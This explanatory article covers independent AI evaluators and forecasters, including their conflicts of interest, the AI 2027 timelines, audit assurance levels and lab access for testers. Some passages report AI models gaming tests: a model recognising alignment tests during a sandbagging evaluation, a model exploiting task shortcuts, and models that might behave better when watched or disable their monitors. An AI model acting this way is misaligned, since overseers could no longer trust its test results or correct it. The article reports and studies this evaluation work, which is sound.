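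The new rule is sensible, because a job offer can influence even someone who declines it. But a researcher who may want to work at Anthropic in two years has a reason to avoid offending the company now, and no recusal rule can cover offers nobody has made yet.

METR has also acknowledged that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies. Ajeya Cotra, who was responsible for METR's May 2026 report on risks at four companies including OpenAI, is married to Paul Christiano, who now sits on OpenAI's board. A METR staff member told Mother Jones that METR took no lab money and tried to be open about the terms of its investigations because it was extremely important to minimise pressure from professional, material or social connections.

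In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argued that this isn't enough. Gyges praised METR's candour but compared its position with financial auditing, where an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would generally have a conflict of interest. METR also works in a shared research centre in Berkeley that hosts some lab staff. Gyges thought METR would probably have to withdraw altogether by an auditor's standards, and considered it too small to supervise a company like Anthropic.

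The comparison with auditing fairly describes the standard METR would have to meet, but accountancy, unlike AI evaluation, has many qualified people who have never met the client. The people best able to judge a lab's claims have often worked at one, or trained and socialised with people who did, so a strict rule against personal ties would remove much of the expertise that makes the evaluation useful. Publishing the ties is a reasonable compromise while the field is so small, but it would be a poor permanent arrangement, especially if governments start to rely on the results.

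### Should labs pay their evaluators?

Apollo Research, another independent evaluator, takes the opposite position on payment and generally asks the organisations it works for to pay a fair market price. In *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), it argued that evaluation should develop like larger, established industries, in which firms charge for their work.

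Apollo has rules to limit the resulting conflicts. It refuses work if payment depends on the findings. It also turns down separate grants and investments from organisations it evaluates or expects to evaluate, and it removes staff from an evaluation if they have a financial interest in the organisation being evaluated.

These rules address the crudest form of pressure, in which a company pays for a good result, but they do less about an evaluator's reliance on repeat business. A lab that dislikes a report can pay the agreed fee and hire someone else next time. Because there are only a few frontier labs, losing one as a client could be serious, so an evaluator can feel pressure to please a lab even if nothing in its contract requires a good result.

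METR avoids this problem, but its donors pay most of the cost of examining some of the world's richest companies. Donations may be enough to support a staff of 35, but funding the work this way would be harder if Congress passed a bill, under discussion in the summer of 2026, that would require developers of large models to have outside safety audits. Charging the companies would let evaluators grow with the amount of testing the law required. A regulator could reduce the pressure on evaluators by collecting the fees and choosing the evaluator itself, so that a lab could not replace one whose findings it disliked.

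## What did they build at forecasting and policy groups?

Daniel Kokotajlo and Miles Brundage, who both left OpenAI in 2024, founded groups that work on questions that researchers can't yet answer by testing models, such as when AI will take over AI research and how outsiders could check a lab's safety claims. METR and Apollo Research, by contrast, test existing models.

Kokotajlo was a forecaster before he worked at a lab. In 2021 he published *What 2026 Looks Like*, an account of how AI might develop over the next five years. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* judges that he got most of it right, even though he wrote it when almost nobody outside the field had talked to an AI. Some of his dates were too late. He expected American limits on chip exports to China in mid-2024 and an AI victory over people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but both came in late 2022. He also expected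 a rise in AI propaganda that had not come by 2025. The blog's author was already volunteering for Kokotajlo's project, so this is a friendly verdict, though readers can check the dates themselves.

OpenAI hired him about a year after the post. He had promised a sequel about 2027 and beyond, but the company limited how far he could speculate in public, and he did not publish one while he worked there. After leaving, he founded the AI Futures Project to write it.

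### How the authors built AI 2027

The sequel, *AI 2027*, came out in April 2025. In the story, AI agents improve gradually through 2025 and 2026. In 2027 they become good enough at coding to speed up AI research, and AI passes human level around the middle of the year. Superintelligence, meaning AI far better than any human expert, arrives by early 2028. China steals the leading American model, the two countries race, and in one ending AI wipes out humanity.

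The team also ran a role-playing exercise more than 30 times, with players including lab researchers, congressional staff and journalists. The exercise begins in April 2027, when an American company has just built a "superhuman coder". According to the AI 2027 website, the exercise informed the team's thinking about how things might go.

Most of the later dates depend on when that coder arrives. Under the definition in *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), a company could use 5% of its computing power to run 30 copies of the coder for each of its human research engineers, and each copy would finish coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer.

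The scenario was mostly written, and the views behind it already formed, before METR published its time-horizon chart in March 2025, so the forecast is better read as a check on the scenario's dates than as their source.

Its first method extends METR's trend, starting from a horizon of 15 minutes at 80% reliability and assuming that the horizon doubles every 4.5 months. The result also depends heavily on how long a horizon a superhuman coder needs, for which Nikola Jurkovic's median was 1.5 months of human work and Eli Lifland's was 10 years. It depends heavily, too, on whether the doublings get faster. Lifland gave a 45% chance, and Jurkovic 40%, that each doubling would take 10% less time than the one before.

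With a working year of 2,000 hours, these assumptions give the following times from March 2025:

| Horizon needed | Number of doublings | Steady doubling | Each doubling 10% faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months | About 10 | 45 months | 29 months |
| 10 years | About 16 | 73 months | 37 months |

Lifland requires a time horizon 80 times as long as Jurkovic's, but if each doubling takes less time than the last, reaching it takes only about eight months longer. Even an infinitely long horizon would arrive within 45 months, so anyone who assumes this speed-up is almost bound to get an early date. The full simulation then adds time for making the coder cheap and fast enough, and subtracts time because labs may have better models than the public and AI may speed up its own development.

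The second method starts from a prediction that models would match the best people in 2026 on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. It then adds time for the things that make real work harder, such as huge codebases and vague instructions. Lifland's median estimates for these difficulties add up to about 42 months at the 2024 pace of progress, and those of the forecasting company FutureSearch add up to about 75.

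The model shortens the total to account for AI speeding up the research, but a bug in the code overstated the speedup. In one example the authors gave, AI should have made progress 1.87 times as fast at the halfway point, but the code made it 3.06 times as fast. They disclosed the bug in December 2025 and said it had shifted the median by about nine months.

Even in April 2025, the forecasters' overall medians were later than the scenario's title suggests: 2028 for Jurkovic, 2030 for Lifland and 2033 for FutureSearch. FutureSearch (2025) expected companies such as OpenAI to put consumer revenue ahead of building transformative AI. *Comments on AI 2027* called the title very odd, because by the authors' own numbers the warning would look false just before people needed it. One of the authors replied that 2027 was roughly the most likely single year for each of the people who wrote the timelines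 forecast. This is consistent with later medians, since most of the probability can still fall after the most likely year. But few people who see only the title will work this out, so the complaint was fair.

### The dates moved later, then sooner

Lifland pushed both models' forecasts back by two years in May 2025, in response to feedback. That December, AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) replaced them and put the full automation of coding three to five years later than they had. Most of the change came from a more cautious view of how much AI would speed up research before it could do all the coding, and less came from new evidence. The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’, expert warns* reported that the group had delayed its "doom timeline".

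In April 2026, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the delayed dates about 1.5 years earlier because coding agents had improved faster than expected. The milestone was now an "automated coder", an AI that a company would rather keep than its entire human software staff. Kokotajlo's median went from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Kokotajlo's change was partly a judgement call. He had thought an automated coder would need an 80% time horizon of three years, but he cut this to one year because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him.

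By August the group had found a method it preferred. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, estimated coding "uplift", or how much AI speeds up a lab's software engineers. They assumed that uplift minus one doubles at regular intervals. Kokotajlo put current uplift at 2x, the doubling time at five months and the uplift of an automated coder at 20x. Uplift minus one then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months. That puts the automated coder in May 2028. But based on a METR study, he thought current uplift could be as low as 1.04x, in which case the same calculation gives spring 2030.

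The biggest change came in November, after METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, mostly because of AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all now expected a "superhuman AI researcher", a system that a company would rather keep than its human researchers, in 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed development. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

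Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of a speed-up this large at less than 4%. That is a good reason to distrust the model, and they had not worked out what was wrong with it. They still used a version of it, filtered to match the new estimate, alongside simpler extrapolations that mostly gave dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028.

The new estimate is also uncertain. METR would not have been surprised by a speed-up from 1.3x to 3x, and Mother Jones reported that Anthropic had redacted the most important evidence. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi agreed that the forecast dates should be earlier but put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He also complained that people should have made much of this update months before.

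### What has come true so far

AI Futures Project has graded its AI 2027 scenario against events twice. *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that measurable progress had gone at about 65% of the predicted pace, so a year of real progress covered about eight months of the scenario. By August 2026 the estimate had risen to 70–90%, depending on which measures the group included.

They thought the section on early 2026, "Coding Automation", was very accurate and the next section less so. They had expected the Chinese government to merge the country's AI projects and make computing power a priority, but saw no sign of either. The scenario put Chinese models about six months behind the best American ones, while one analysis found a gap of about four months. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* named the prediction about public attention to AI as the biggest error, because the survey they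 had chosen to measure it showed no increase. They also judged that the leading labs were less secure than the scenario had assumed.

The forecasters graded their own predictions, and the most important ones, about 2027, can't be checked yet. But the forecast was only about 10–40% too fast, which is much better than most people would have managed in April 2025.

Naam disagrees, because in the data from OpenAI and Google that he also used against METR's chart, the real research tasks that models can handle are far shorter than the scenario predicted. The two assessments mostly measure different things, since the authors' grades combine many indicators and Naam concentrates on how long a real task AI can finish. His measure is closer to what the scenario needs, because an AI that can't finish messy research tasks can't take over a lab's research. The METR report on Anthropic found that research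 was already speeding up, which is evidence against his view. Both companies' data would have to be public to settle this.

Other critics objected to the whole exercise. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called the narrative "pure science fiction mumbo jumbo". *AI as Normal Technology*, which predicts that AI will spread slowly, disagrees with AI Futures Project about what happens once AI can improve itself. The group replied in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* that self-improvement would probably begin within two to ten years and would make today's judgements about what AI can't do irrelevant.

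Saffron Huang made a different complaint in Reboot's *The Future is Constructed, Not Predicted*. She thought such a polished story, from people who advertised their forecasting credentials, would make one future seem inevitable. She thought they could instead have explained what drives AI progress and how readers might change its direction. The scenario's website did offer $2,500 for good alternative scenarios, but this does little to address her objection.

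### A plan, and an estimate of six weeks' delay

The group gave a fuller answer in July 2026 with *AI 2040: Plan A*. According to Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence* (2026), it proposes slowing research so that superintelligence does not arrive until 2040. The United States and China would agree to pause frontier research temporarily, with measures to stop either from cheating. Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* described the plan as surprisingly optimistic about economic growth and its picture of world leaders cooperating as "a bit like a fairy tale". Kokotajlo said the aim was careful analysis, not persuasion, and hoped others would write a more compelling version.

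The group can also use its model to estimate the effect of a lab's promises. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic announced that it would delay pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) for its next model by at least six weeks. The next day, Lifland estimated in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026) that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

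The figure is so low because Anthropic did not stop its research, and its staff can keep finding improvements while the training run waits. Lifland thought the model slightly underestimated the delay. By comparison, he expected that if Anthropic consistently waited 14 days before using each new AI model for AI research, full automation of that research would come about two weeks later.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called six weeks "substantial" because American labs are rarely more than a few months apart, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. He was measuring what Anthropic might lose to competitors, which can be a lot even when a delay adds very little safety. Lifland was measuring how much time the world might gain. The estimate of two to three days comes from the same family of models that did not predict the autumn's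 speed-up, so the exact number deserves little trust, but the reason for expecting a small number is more convincing.

### AVERI and its four levels of assurance

Brundage co-founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a think tank, in 2025 and launched it in January 2026. He wrote in *The Launch of AVERI* that it aims to make outside auditing of frontier AI "effective and universal". A long paper by contributors from dozens of organisations accompanied the launch. *Frontier AI Auditing* calls for auditors to have secure access to non-public information and to examine the whole company, including its internal use of AI, its information security and how it makes safety decisions. A lab employee could hardly have published a call for outsiders to inspect his own employer's decisions without a difficult review.

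The paper proposes four AI Assurance Levels. Higher levels require more access and justify more confidence in the findings. Suppose a lab claims that its AI agents cannot switch off the system that monitors them. An auditor's conclusion might look like this:

| Level | What the auditor might conclude |
|---|---|
| 1 (limited assurance) | The monitor worked in a short set of tests, assuming the lab described its systems accurately. |
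| 2 | Internal records and interviews also suggest that staff keep the monitor running in daily work. |
| 3 | The auditor attacked the monitor on the lab's internal systems and found no way around it. |
| 4 (very high assurance) | The monitor works, and the auditor would probably have noticed if the lab had tried to fake the result. |

The paper recommends level 1 as the baseline for frontier AI generally. The highest level is meant to be strong enough for a treaty, under which one country would have to trust an audit of another country's labs. In a conversation published in April 2026, Rozenshtein and Brundage (2026) discussed the difficulty of trusting an audit as the "Volkswagen problem", after the carmaker whose diesel engines ran more cleanly during emissions tests than on the road. An AI model might also behave better when it detects a test, and a company might show auditors something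 other than what it normally uses.

It is unclear whether any audit or law has used the levels yet. Brundage and Rozenshtein discussed weaknesses in two state laws on frontier AI, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. In November 2026, Mother Jones described requirements for independent audits as taking shape only slowly. According to The Decoder, Brundage hopes that insurers and business customers will demand audits before they cover or buy AI systems, so that audits don't depend on legislation alone.

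According to AllMind's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*, AVERI had raised $7.5 million by its launch and was aiming for $13 million, enough to pay for 14 staff for two years. At that rate, the $7.5 million would last about 14 months. The donors include the grant-maker Coefficient Giving and the AI Underwriting Company, whose business could benefit if audits became standard.

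AVERI accepts free use of models from frontier developers but no cash, according to TBPN Digest's *Miles Brundage launches AVERI, an independent AI auditing institute* (2026). Unlike METR, it takes donations from AI company employees. Brundage says these donors "know where the bodies are buried" and want more accountability. That may be true, but many of them also own shares in the companies. Their financial interest would matter more if AVERI moved from writing standards to auditing labs itself.

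### Eleos and the value of a lab background

Rosie Campbell had already worked on the possibility of sentient AI at OpenAI, and moving to Eleos gave her more time for it. In 2025 Eleos assessed the welfare of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 before its release, partly by interviewing the model, and Anthropic published the findings in the model's system card.

Campbell's and Brundage's years at OpenAI probably improved their later work. In The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*, Brundage said he had learned at OpenAI that companies were still working out the norms for this kind of testing. Someone who has watched a lab decide what to test and what to tell the public should know better than most outsiders what an auditor needs to examine.

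The case that lab experience shaped the work is weaker for AI 2027. Kokotajlo wrote his most successful forecast before OpenAI hired him, and the timelines model drew mainly on METR's public data. Lifland and Jurkovic wrote most of that model, and neither is known to have worked at a frontier lab. Kokotajlo's time at OpenAI did help get the work noticed. Semafor introduced him as a former OpenAI researcher, and Fortune similarly identified Brundage by his old job in its headline *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026).

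Leopold Aschenbrenner, another former OpenAI researcher, predicted AGI by 2027 in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, which was widely read in policy circles, according to The Star's *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025). *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026), an outside review from mid-2026, graded eight of the essay's main predictions. Three were on track, four were open or too early to judge, and one, that open-source models would fade, was clearly wrong.

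## What access did they lose, and how much came back?

Forecasters can work largely from public information, as Kokotajlo's group did, but model testers depend on what the labs choose to share. Researchers who left labs for a government institute or METR could still sometimes use unreleased models, but usually for only days and without the weights or a description of how the lab had trained the model.

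The table below shows what each group could usually see in 2025 and 2026. It is a rough guide because labs agree on terms separately with each tester. "Reasoning text", also called chain of thought, is the working a model writes before its answer.

| | Lab employee | Government tester | Private evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released models | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Unreleased models | Yes, if the job requires it | Often, under voluntary agreements | Sometimes, for a particular evaluation |
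| Reasoning text | Yes, if the job requires it | Sometimes | Sometimes |
| Weights | Some staff | Not usually, except for open-weight models | Not usually, except for open-weight models |
| Training methods | Some staff, on a need-to-know basis | No, at the UK institute | Very little |
| Internal documents | Many | A few, chosen by the lab | A few, chosen by the lab |
| Computing power for full-scale training | Some teams | No | No |

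Many safety researchers had less access to lose by leaving than outsiders might assume. At OpenAI, only staff who need the training environments and most valuable algorithmic secrets have access to them, and managers repeatedly refused the Superalignment team's requests for chips.

The best documented example of government access comes from 2025, when the UK institute attacked OpenAI's defences against biological misuse. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the institute's testers had access to prototypes of unreleased safeguards, model versions without some of the usual guardrails, and the company's internal policy on biological misuse. They could also read the reasoning text of OpenAI's safety-monitoring models, and OpenAI switched off the system that would have banned their accounts. A real attacker has none of these advantages. All of them helped the institute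 test the safeguards around a model, and the list doesn't include access to weights or training methods.

OpenAI has given private evaluators some of the same access. It supplied early versions of GPT-5 and selected internal test results, and gave several organisations the model's reasoning text, according to its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). But *Frontier AI Auditing* found in January 2026 that most outside assessments still relied on public information and products.

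### What testers miss without deeper access

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues divide access to a model into three kinds in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026). With black-box access, a tester sends prompts and reads the answers, sometimes with the reasoning text. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probability the model gave to each possible next word. White-box access adds the model's full internal activity and the ability to retrain the model. They found that outside evaluators usually had black-box access, little technical information, and days rather than weeks for testing. The UK institute and Apollo Research each had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release in 2025.

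Access to a model's reasoning text can change an evaluator's conclusion. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes how Apollo tested whether GPT-5.5 would deliberately underperform. Apollo gave the model reason to think that a high score could lead OpenAI to remove some of its knowledge or block its release. GPT-5.5 still answered correctly, but in 52% of these runs its reasoning text contained clear signs that it recognised a test of its alignment, compared with none in the control runs. It may have behaved well because it recognised the test, and Apollo could not have discovered this from the answers alone. METR and Apollo have had access to reasoning text in OpenAI evaluations since GPT-5.

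Too little testing time can also make a model look more capable than it is. METR's first analysis of GPT-5.4 gave a time horizon of about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that the model had earned some of its score by exploiting shortcuts in the tasks, and the estimate fell to about six hours. A tester with less than a week may have to either publish the uncorrected estimate or publish nothing.

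Labs have some good reasons to limit access. Researchers have shown that the probabilities available through grey-box access can reveal a model's size and parts of its design. An evaluator who works for several labs could accidentally carry one lab's ideas to another, and a dishonest one could use a model without guardrails to plan a cyberattack. Attackers also target evaluators. METR's *Updates* mention two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key for using public models. METR believes no sensitive information was reached in either incident.

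Charnock and colleagues think labs could probably manage these risks with methods other industries already use, such as temporary accounts and supervised reading rooms. A lab can also let a tester run analyses on a model through a controlled interface without handing over the weights. But these measures take staff time, and some of the more ambitious tools for sharing secrets safely are still too slow or cumbersome to use on a large scale. Security is therefore a better argument for withholding the weights than for limiting a tester to five days.

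### The low point in 2024

METR's access had been limited from the start. When METR, then called ARC Evals, tested GPT-4, it could use several early versions but could not fine-tune them (train them further for particular tasks). It never received the version OpenAI released, which could handle longer texts and solve problems better. The work was confidential, and nobody formally expected it to influence the release. METR later asked people not to describe this work, or its early work on Claude, as an audit.

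In May 2024 Zach Stein-Perlman, who was tracking the labs' safety practices, reported that METR had apparently stopped getting access to models before release. He found public evidence of such access only for GPT-4 and Claude 2, both in the first half of 2023, though many people in AI safety assumed it was routine. The only recent case he knew of a lab sharing a model with a specialist evaluator before release was Google DeepMind's sharing with the UK institute, which he considered minimal. He later corrected his post, which had missed that other outside groups tested Gemini 1.5 Pro for several weeks and could turn its safety filters down or off.

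METR's statements support him, though public evidence can't rule out secret access. METR wrote that it wanted formal arrangements with guaranteed access and did not yet have any.

In an online reply, Barnes accepted that METR could not promise thorough evaluations of every leading lab's models at short notice, but she thought the labs' willingness to share access and information was a bigger limit than METR's capacity or expertise. She pointed to help that would take METR little work, such as commenting on a lab's draft safety policy, checking the lab's evaluations against a list of good practices, or placing a METR employee in the lab as an observer. Barnes had an interest in blaming the labs, but these examples are persuasive because even a very small organisation has time to comment on a draft.

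The practical obstacles also seem to have been modest. Someone involved in METR's early work with Anthropic recalled that Anthropic was rebuilding the system that ran its models and that both organisations kept changing their contact people. But once setup was done, sharing a model took little more than clicking a button.

### Did the labs break a promise to Britain?

In April 2024, Politico reported that leading labs had not given the UK institute the early access they had promised. According to a summary by the non-profit Center for AI Safety, only Google DeepMind had shared its models before release, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not. Anthropic had released Claude 3 that March without letting the institute test it first. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, told Politico that testing before release was "a nice idea but very difficult to implement". Meta argued that it was an American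 company and should answer to American regulators. People at other labs worried about leaking trade secrets and delaying releases.

It is less clear whether the labs had promised anything. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, announced at the November 2023 summit that governments and companies had agreed to test new models before release. UKTN's *Companies agree to test safety of AI models before release, says Sunak* (2023) noted that nobody knew whether the agreement was binding. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* says without qualification that Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic had committed to giving the AI Safety Institute early access. But nobody seems to have published any such commitment, and some sceptics suspected that journalists had reported a loosely worded summit session as a promise.

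The labs probably agreed to something in conversation. A prime minister named them in public, and none of them denied it when Politico asked. Their silence is fairly weak evidence, since contradicting a prime minister is awkward for a company negotiating with his government. They may have broken the spirit of an informal agreement, but without a written text no one can say that they broke its terms.

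One participant in an online discussion disputed Politico's article, saying they had heard privately from people at the UK institute and at either OpenAI or Anthropic that it was very wrong and that DeepMind wasn't the only lab sharing models early. They said they couldn't give details because the models were still secret. In May the AI Safety Institute reported "real engagement" from leading companies, but mentioned only one frontier model that it had tested before release.

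Both sides could be right, since Politico may have described completed tests accurately but missed others that were under way. There seems to be no real dispute about Claude 3, because Clark defended the lack of testing rather than denying it. Early testing was supposed to be the main practical result of the summit six months earlier, so one model confirmed as tested was disappointing.

### How access recovered

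On 29 August 2024, NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* announced the first formal American agreements. OpenAI and Anthropic had each signed a memorandum under which the US institute would receive major new models before and after release. The institute, working with its British counterpart, would also suggest safety improvements to the companies. These were the sort of written arrangements METR had said it lacked, though the companies had entered into them voluntarily.

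The UK institute has its own voluntary agreements with the main developers. Its joint tests with its US counterpart that autumn and winter showed that early access had begun to work. That December, in *Early access for safety testing*, OpenAI also invited individual safety researchers to apply to use its next models before release.

Access then became deeper and more continuous. While the UK institute tested OpenAI's biological safeguards from May to August 2025, the two teams met about weekly, and OpenAI built special configurations for the next round of attacks.

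Private evaluators gained access too. METR has piloted risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, and published summaries of pre-release evaluations of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and of Claude Opus 5.5 in September. This was a big change from the year or so in which Stein-Perlman could find no sign that METR had seen any unreleased model.

The UK institute's greatest success was gaining access to Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026. The institute was the only government body outside the United States to receive it for safety testing, according to a New York Times article reprinted in Malaysia's *The Star*. The institute published results six days after the announcement.

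This access was enough for a serious test. UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the institute gave the model up to 100 million tokens (small chunks of text) for each attempt at a simulated network attack. Mythos completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts, and its performance was still improving at the token limit. Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, reported that by mid-May the institute had tested a newer version, which succeeded in six of ten attempts and completed a second simulation that the first version had failed. Two years earlier, Anthropic had released Claude 3 without giving the institute a chance to test it.

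### What the labs still withheld

Even with this access, the UK institute's researchers received no information about how the labs create and train their best models. A former lab employee may notice this loss more than any other, because people who work on training can learn things about a model that are very hard to discover by testing it.

Suppose a model passes a test for deception, and its reasoning text looks honest. That text is much weaker evidence of honesty if the lab rewarded the model in training for harmless-looking reasoning. A tester who did not know about the training would probably trust the text too much. Training data also matters, because a model that has already seen a test's answers can score well without the ability the test is meant to measure.

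Testers could in principle get some of this information by asking the lab, but they often have no way to check the reply, as Charnock and colleagues point out. According to *Frontier AI Auditing*, auditors can't yet rule out serious deception by a lab, because the necessary methods and organisations don't exist.

### Britain's access in September 2026

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners on 1 September 2026 without letting the UK institute test it first. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* described this as the first time the institute had missed a pre-release evaluation of an Anthropic model. That can't be right if Politico's account of Claude 3 was accurate, but the release was clearly a break from recent practice. Anthropic said the model was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations", according to Mint's *White House wants US government review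 of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*.

The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that no organisation outside the United States had access to Mythos 5.1. He added that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. The institute had therefore not lost all access to new American models.

Later that month, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share their newest models with the institute until American authorities had reviewed them. The request came from the office of the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

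An unnamed US official told Politico that this had been the policy "with every new frontier model that comes out". The request was for the Americans to go first, so a company could still share a model with Britain after the American review and before the public release. The British test of GPT-6 Astra is therefore compatible with the policy. The later the American review finished, the less time British testers would have.

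The models affected seem to have included Claude Opus 5.5, which came out on 22 September. METR, a private Californian non-profit, published its pre-release evaluation of the model the same day. It had tested a model that the White House had reportedly asked Anthropic to keep from an allied government's testers. In this case, access seems to have depended more on an evaluator's nationality than on whether it was a government body.

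Access returned in October, when the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the institute was evaluating the latest generation of models. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* reported that Narayan attributed the change to a recent summit with King Charles III, where ministers and technology executives talked. The Telegraph wrote that Narayan had lobbied for the change himself.

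The announcement left some doubt about how much access had returned. Narayan named only one model, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, whereas the White House's reported request had concerned OpenAI and Anthropic. He said he was very confident that the institute would be able to test the latest models, but that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". Britain has no major AI developer, so it has little to offer in return for access except the quality of its testing.

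### What evaluators promise in return

Outside testers agree to keep secrets in exchange for early access to models. In February 2026 METR published an outline of its confidentiality rules, which sort information into six levels. Only the researchers working on an evaluation may see an unreleased model's outputs or know which lab made it. Everyone refers to the model by an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", even when talking to someone else who knows which model it is.

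New METR staff practise answering awkward questions in mock conversations. METR warns them not to put sensitive names in calendar entries, which could appear on the screens outside meeting rooms. They should also avoid betting on public prediction markets where they might have inside knowledge. Even confirming that METR doesn't have access to a model counts as a slip, because someone with enough of these denials could work out which models it does have access to.

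METR's staff must not use non-public information to comment on labs. They may make specific points that public evidence supports, for example that one lab's safety policy lacks something METR recommends. They should avoid sweeping claims, such as that no lab's model is close to being able to do a certain task, except in official communications.

Someone who leaves a lab to speak freely, as Brundage did, would still face restrictions at METR, and these would be tightest for the newest models. If a METR researcher has watched an unreleased model carry out a long cyberattack, and a senator then says that AI is years away from doing this, the researcher can mention public results that suggest otherwise but can't reveal the most relevant evidence. However, METR can publish findings about a lab that the lab's own employees would struggle to get approved.

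METR and others' freedom to publish depends on their contracts. OpenAI reviews and approves publications from outside assessments to protect confidential information and check the facts. It has published extracts from its agreements. One allows an evaluator to use its work for non-commercial research and academic publication, but requires written approval before the evaluator publishes anything. The evaluator's results and the terms of the agreement are both confidential. Another extract allows academic publication without approval if the results come from a publicly available version of the technology. It also ends most confidentiality duties after two years, though trade secrets stay protected for longer.

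It is reasonable for a company to check an evaluator's facts, since an evaluator can misunderstand a system it has used for a week, but the company doesn't need the right to approve the whole publication to do that. There is no public evidence that OpenAI has used this right to suppress a damaging finding, though an evaluator bound by these terms might not be free to say so if it had. OpenAI deserves some credit for publishing the clauses, since outsiders can rarely see such terms, as *Frontier AI Auditing* notes.

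### Does any law give evaluators a right to access?

*AI giants are shying from safety pledges and pushing voluntary model testing* (Hersey, September 2025) reported that no rulebook required AI developers to share their models for evaluation. A year later, Britain and the United States still relied mainly on voluntary arrangements. The British government had said in 2024 that it planned "targeted, binding requirements" for the safe development of frontier AI, but in October 2026 the institute's early access depended on voluntary agreements. The American testing framework that followed Trump's June order was also voluntary.

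The European Union comes closest to requiring AI companies to give outside evaluators access to their models. Companies that sign its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice must give these evaluators "appropriate" access, information and time. Signing is voluntary, but companies that sign can use the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which is binding.

How much this requires depends on the meaning of "appropriate". Under the code it can mean best practice, the state of the art, or something more innovative. Charnock and colleagues suggest a level of access to match each standard:

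| Standard in the code | Suggested access | When it might be suitable |
|---|---|---|
| Best practice | Black-box, with minimal information | A minor update, or a new model that poses little risk |
| State of the art | Grey-box, with substantial information | A significant jump in ability |
| More innovative | White-box, with comprehensive information | A very large jump, or a release decision that depends on the result |

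On this reading, a company could meet the lowest standard by offering roughly the level of access that outside testers complained about in 2025. The mapping is only a proposal, however, and European regulators could demand more. AEF-1, a separate standard for outside evaluations, has a similar weakness because it calls for "sufficient technical access" without detailing what each kind of test needs.

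A commenter on Stein-Perlman's post proposed a rule that would be much easier to check. If at least ten people at a lab can use a model, at least one person at METR should be able to use it. A law would substitute a government-approved auditor for METR. The rule would also cover models that a lab uses internally and never releases, which testing before release can miss entirely. It would not cover training methods or weights, though, and a lab would need to keep honest records of who can use each model.

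### How much safety research needs a lab?

Irving no longer thinks most of the safety research he wants to do has to be done at a lab. In *Reflections on AISI*, he says only "a certain slice" does, such as work that needs full-scale reinforcement learning or full white-box access to the most capable models.

Reinforcement learning trains a model by having it attempt huge numbers of tasks and strengthening the behaviour that scores well. A researcher might want to know whether a model becomes more deceptive during this training. An outsider can test this on a small model, but only a lab has the computing power, tasks and code to test it at the scale where the answer matters most.

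Irving thinks people at labs come to overrate this part of the field because they have an advantage there over everyone else. They tend to choose work that their employer's resources make possible, and after a while they see that work as the whole field.

OpenAI's release of its open-weight model gpt-oss shows how outsiders can contribute with the limited access a lab gives them. OpenAI wanted to know how dangerous the model could become if a malicious user retrained it for biology or hacking. It chose this question and ran the tests itself, and invited METR and others to review its methods over several weeks. It did not ask them to repeat the experiments, because few organisations outside the major labs had the infrastructure or expertise to do so.

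Open-weight models also give researchers outside the labs white-box access, and the best ones were only about four to seven months behind closed models in the UK institute's hacking tests. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, as METR estimated, the newest closed models can handle tasks two to four times as long as the best open ones can. That gap matters a lot for assessing the danger of a particular new model, but much less for studying how training changes a model's behaviour, if the same effect appears in slightly older models.

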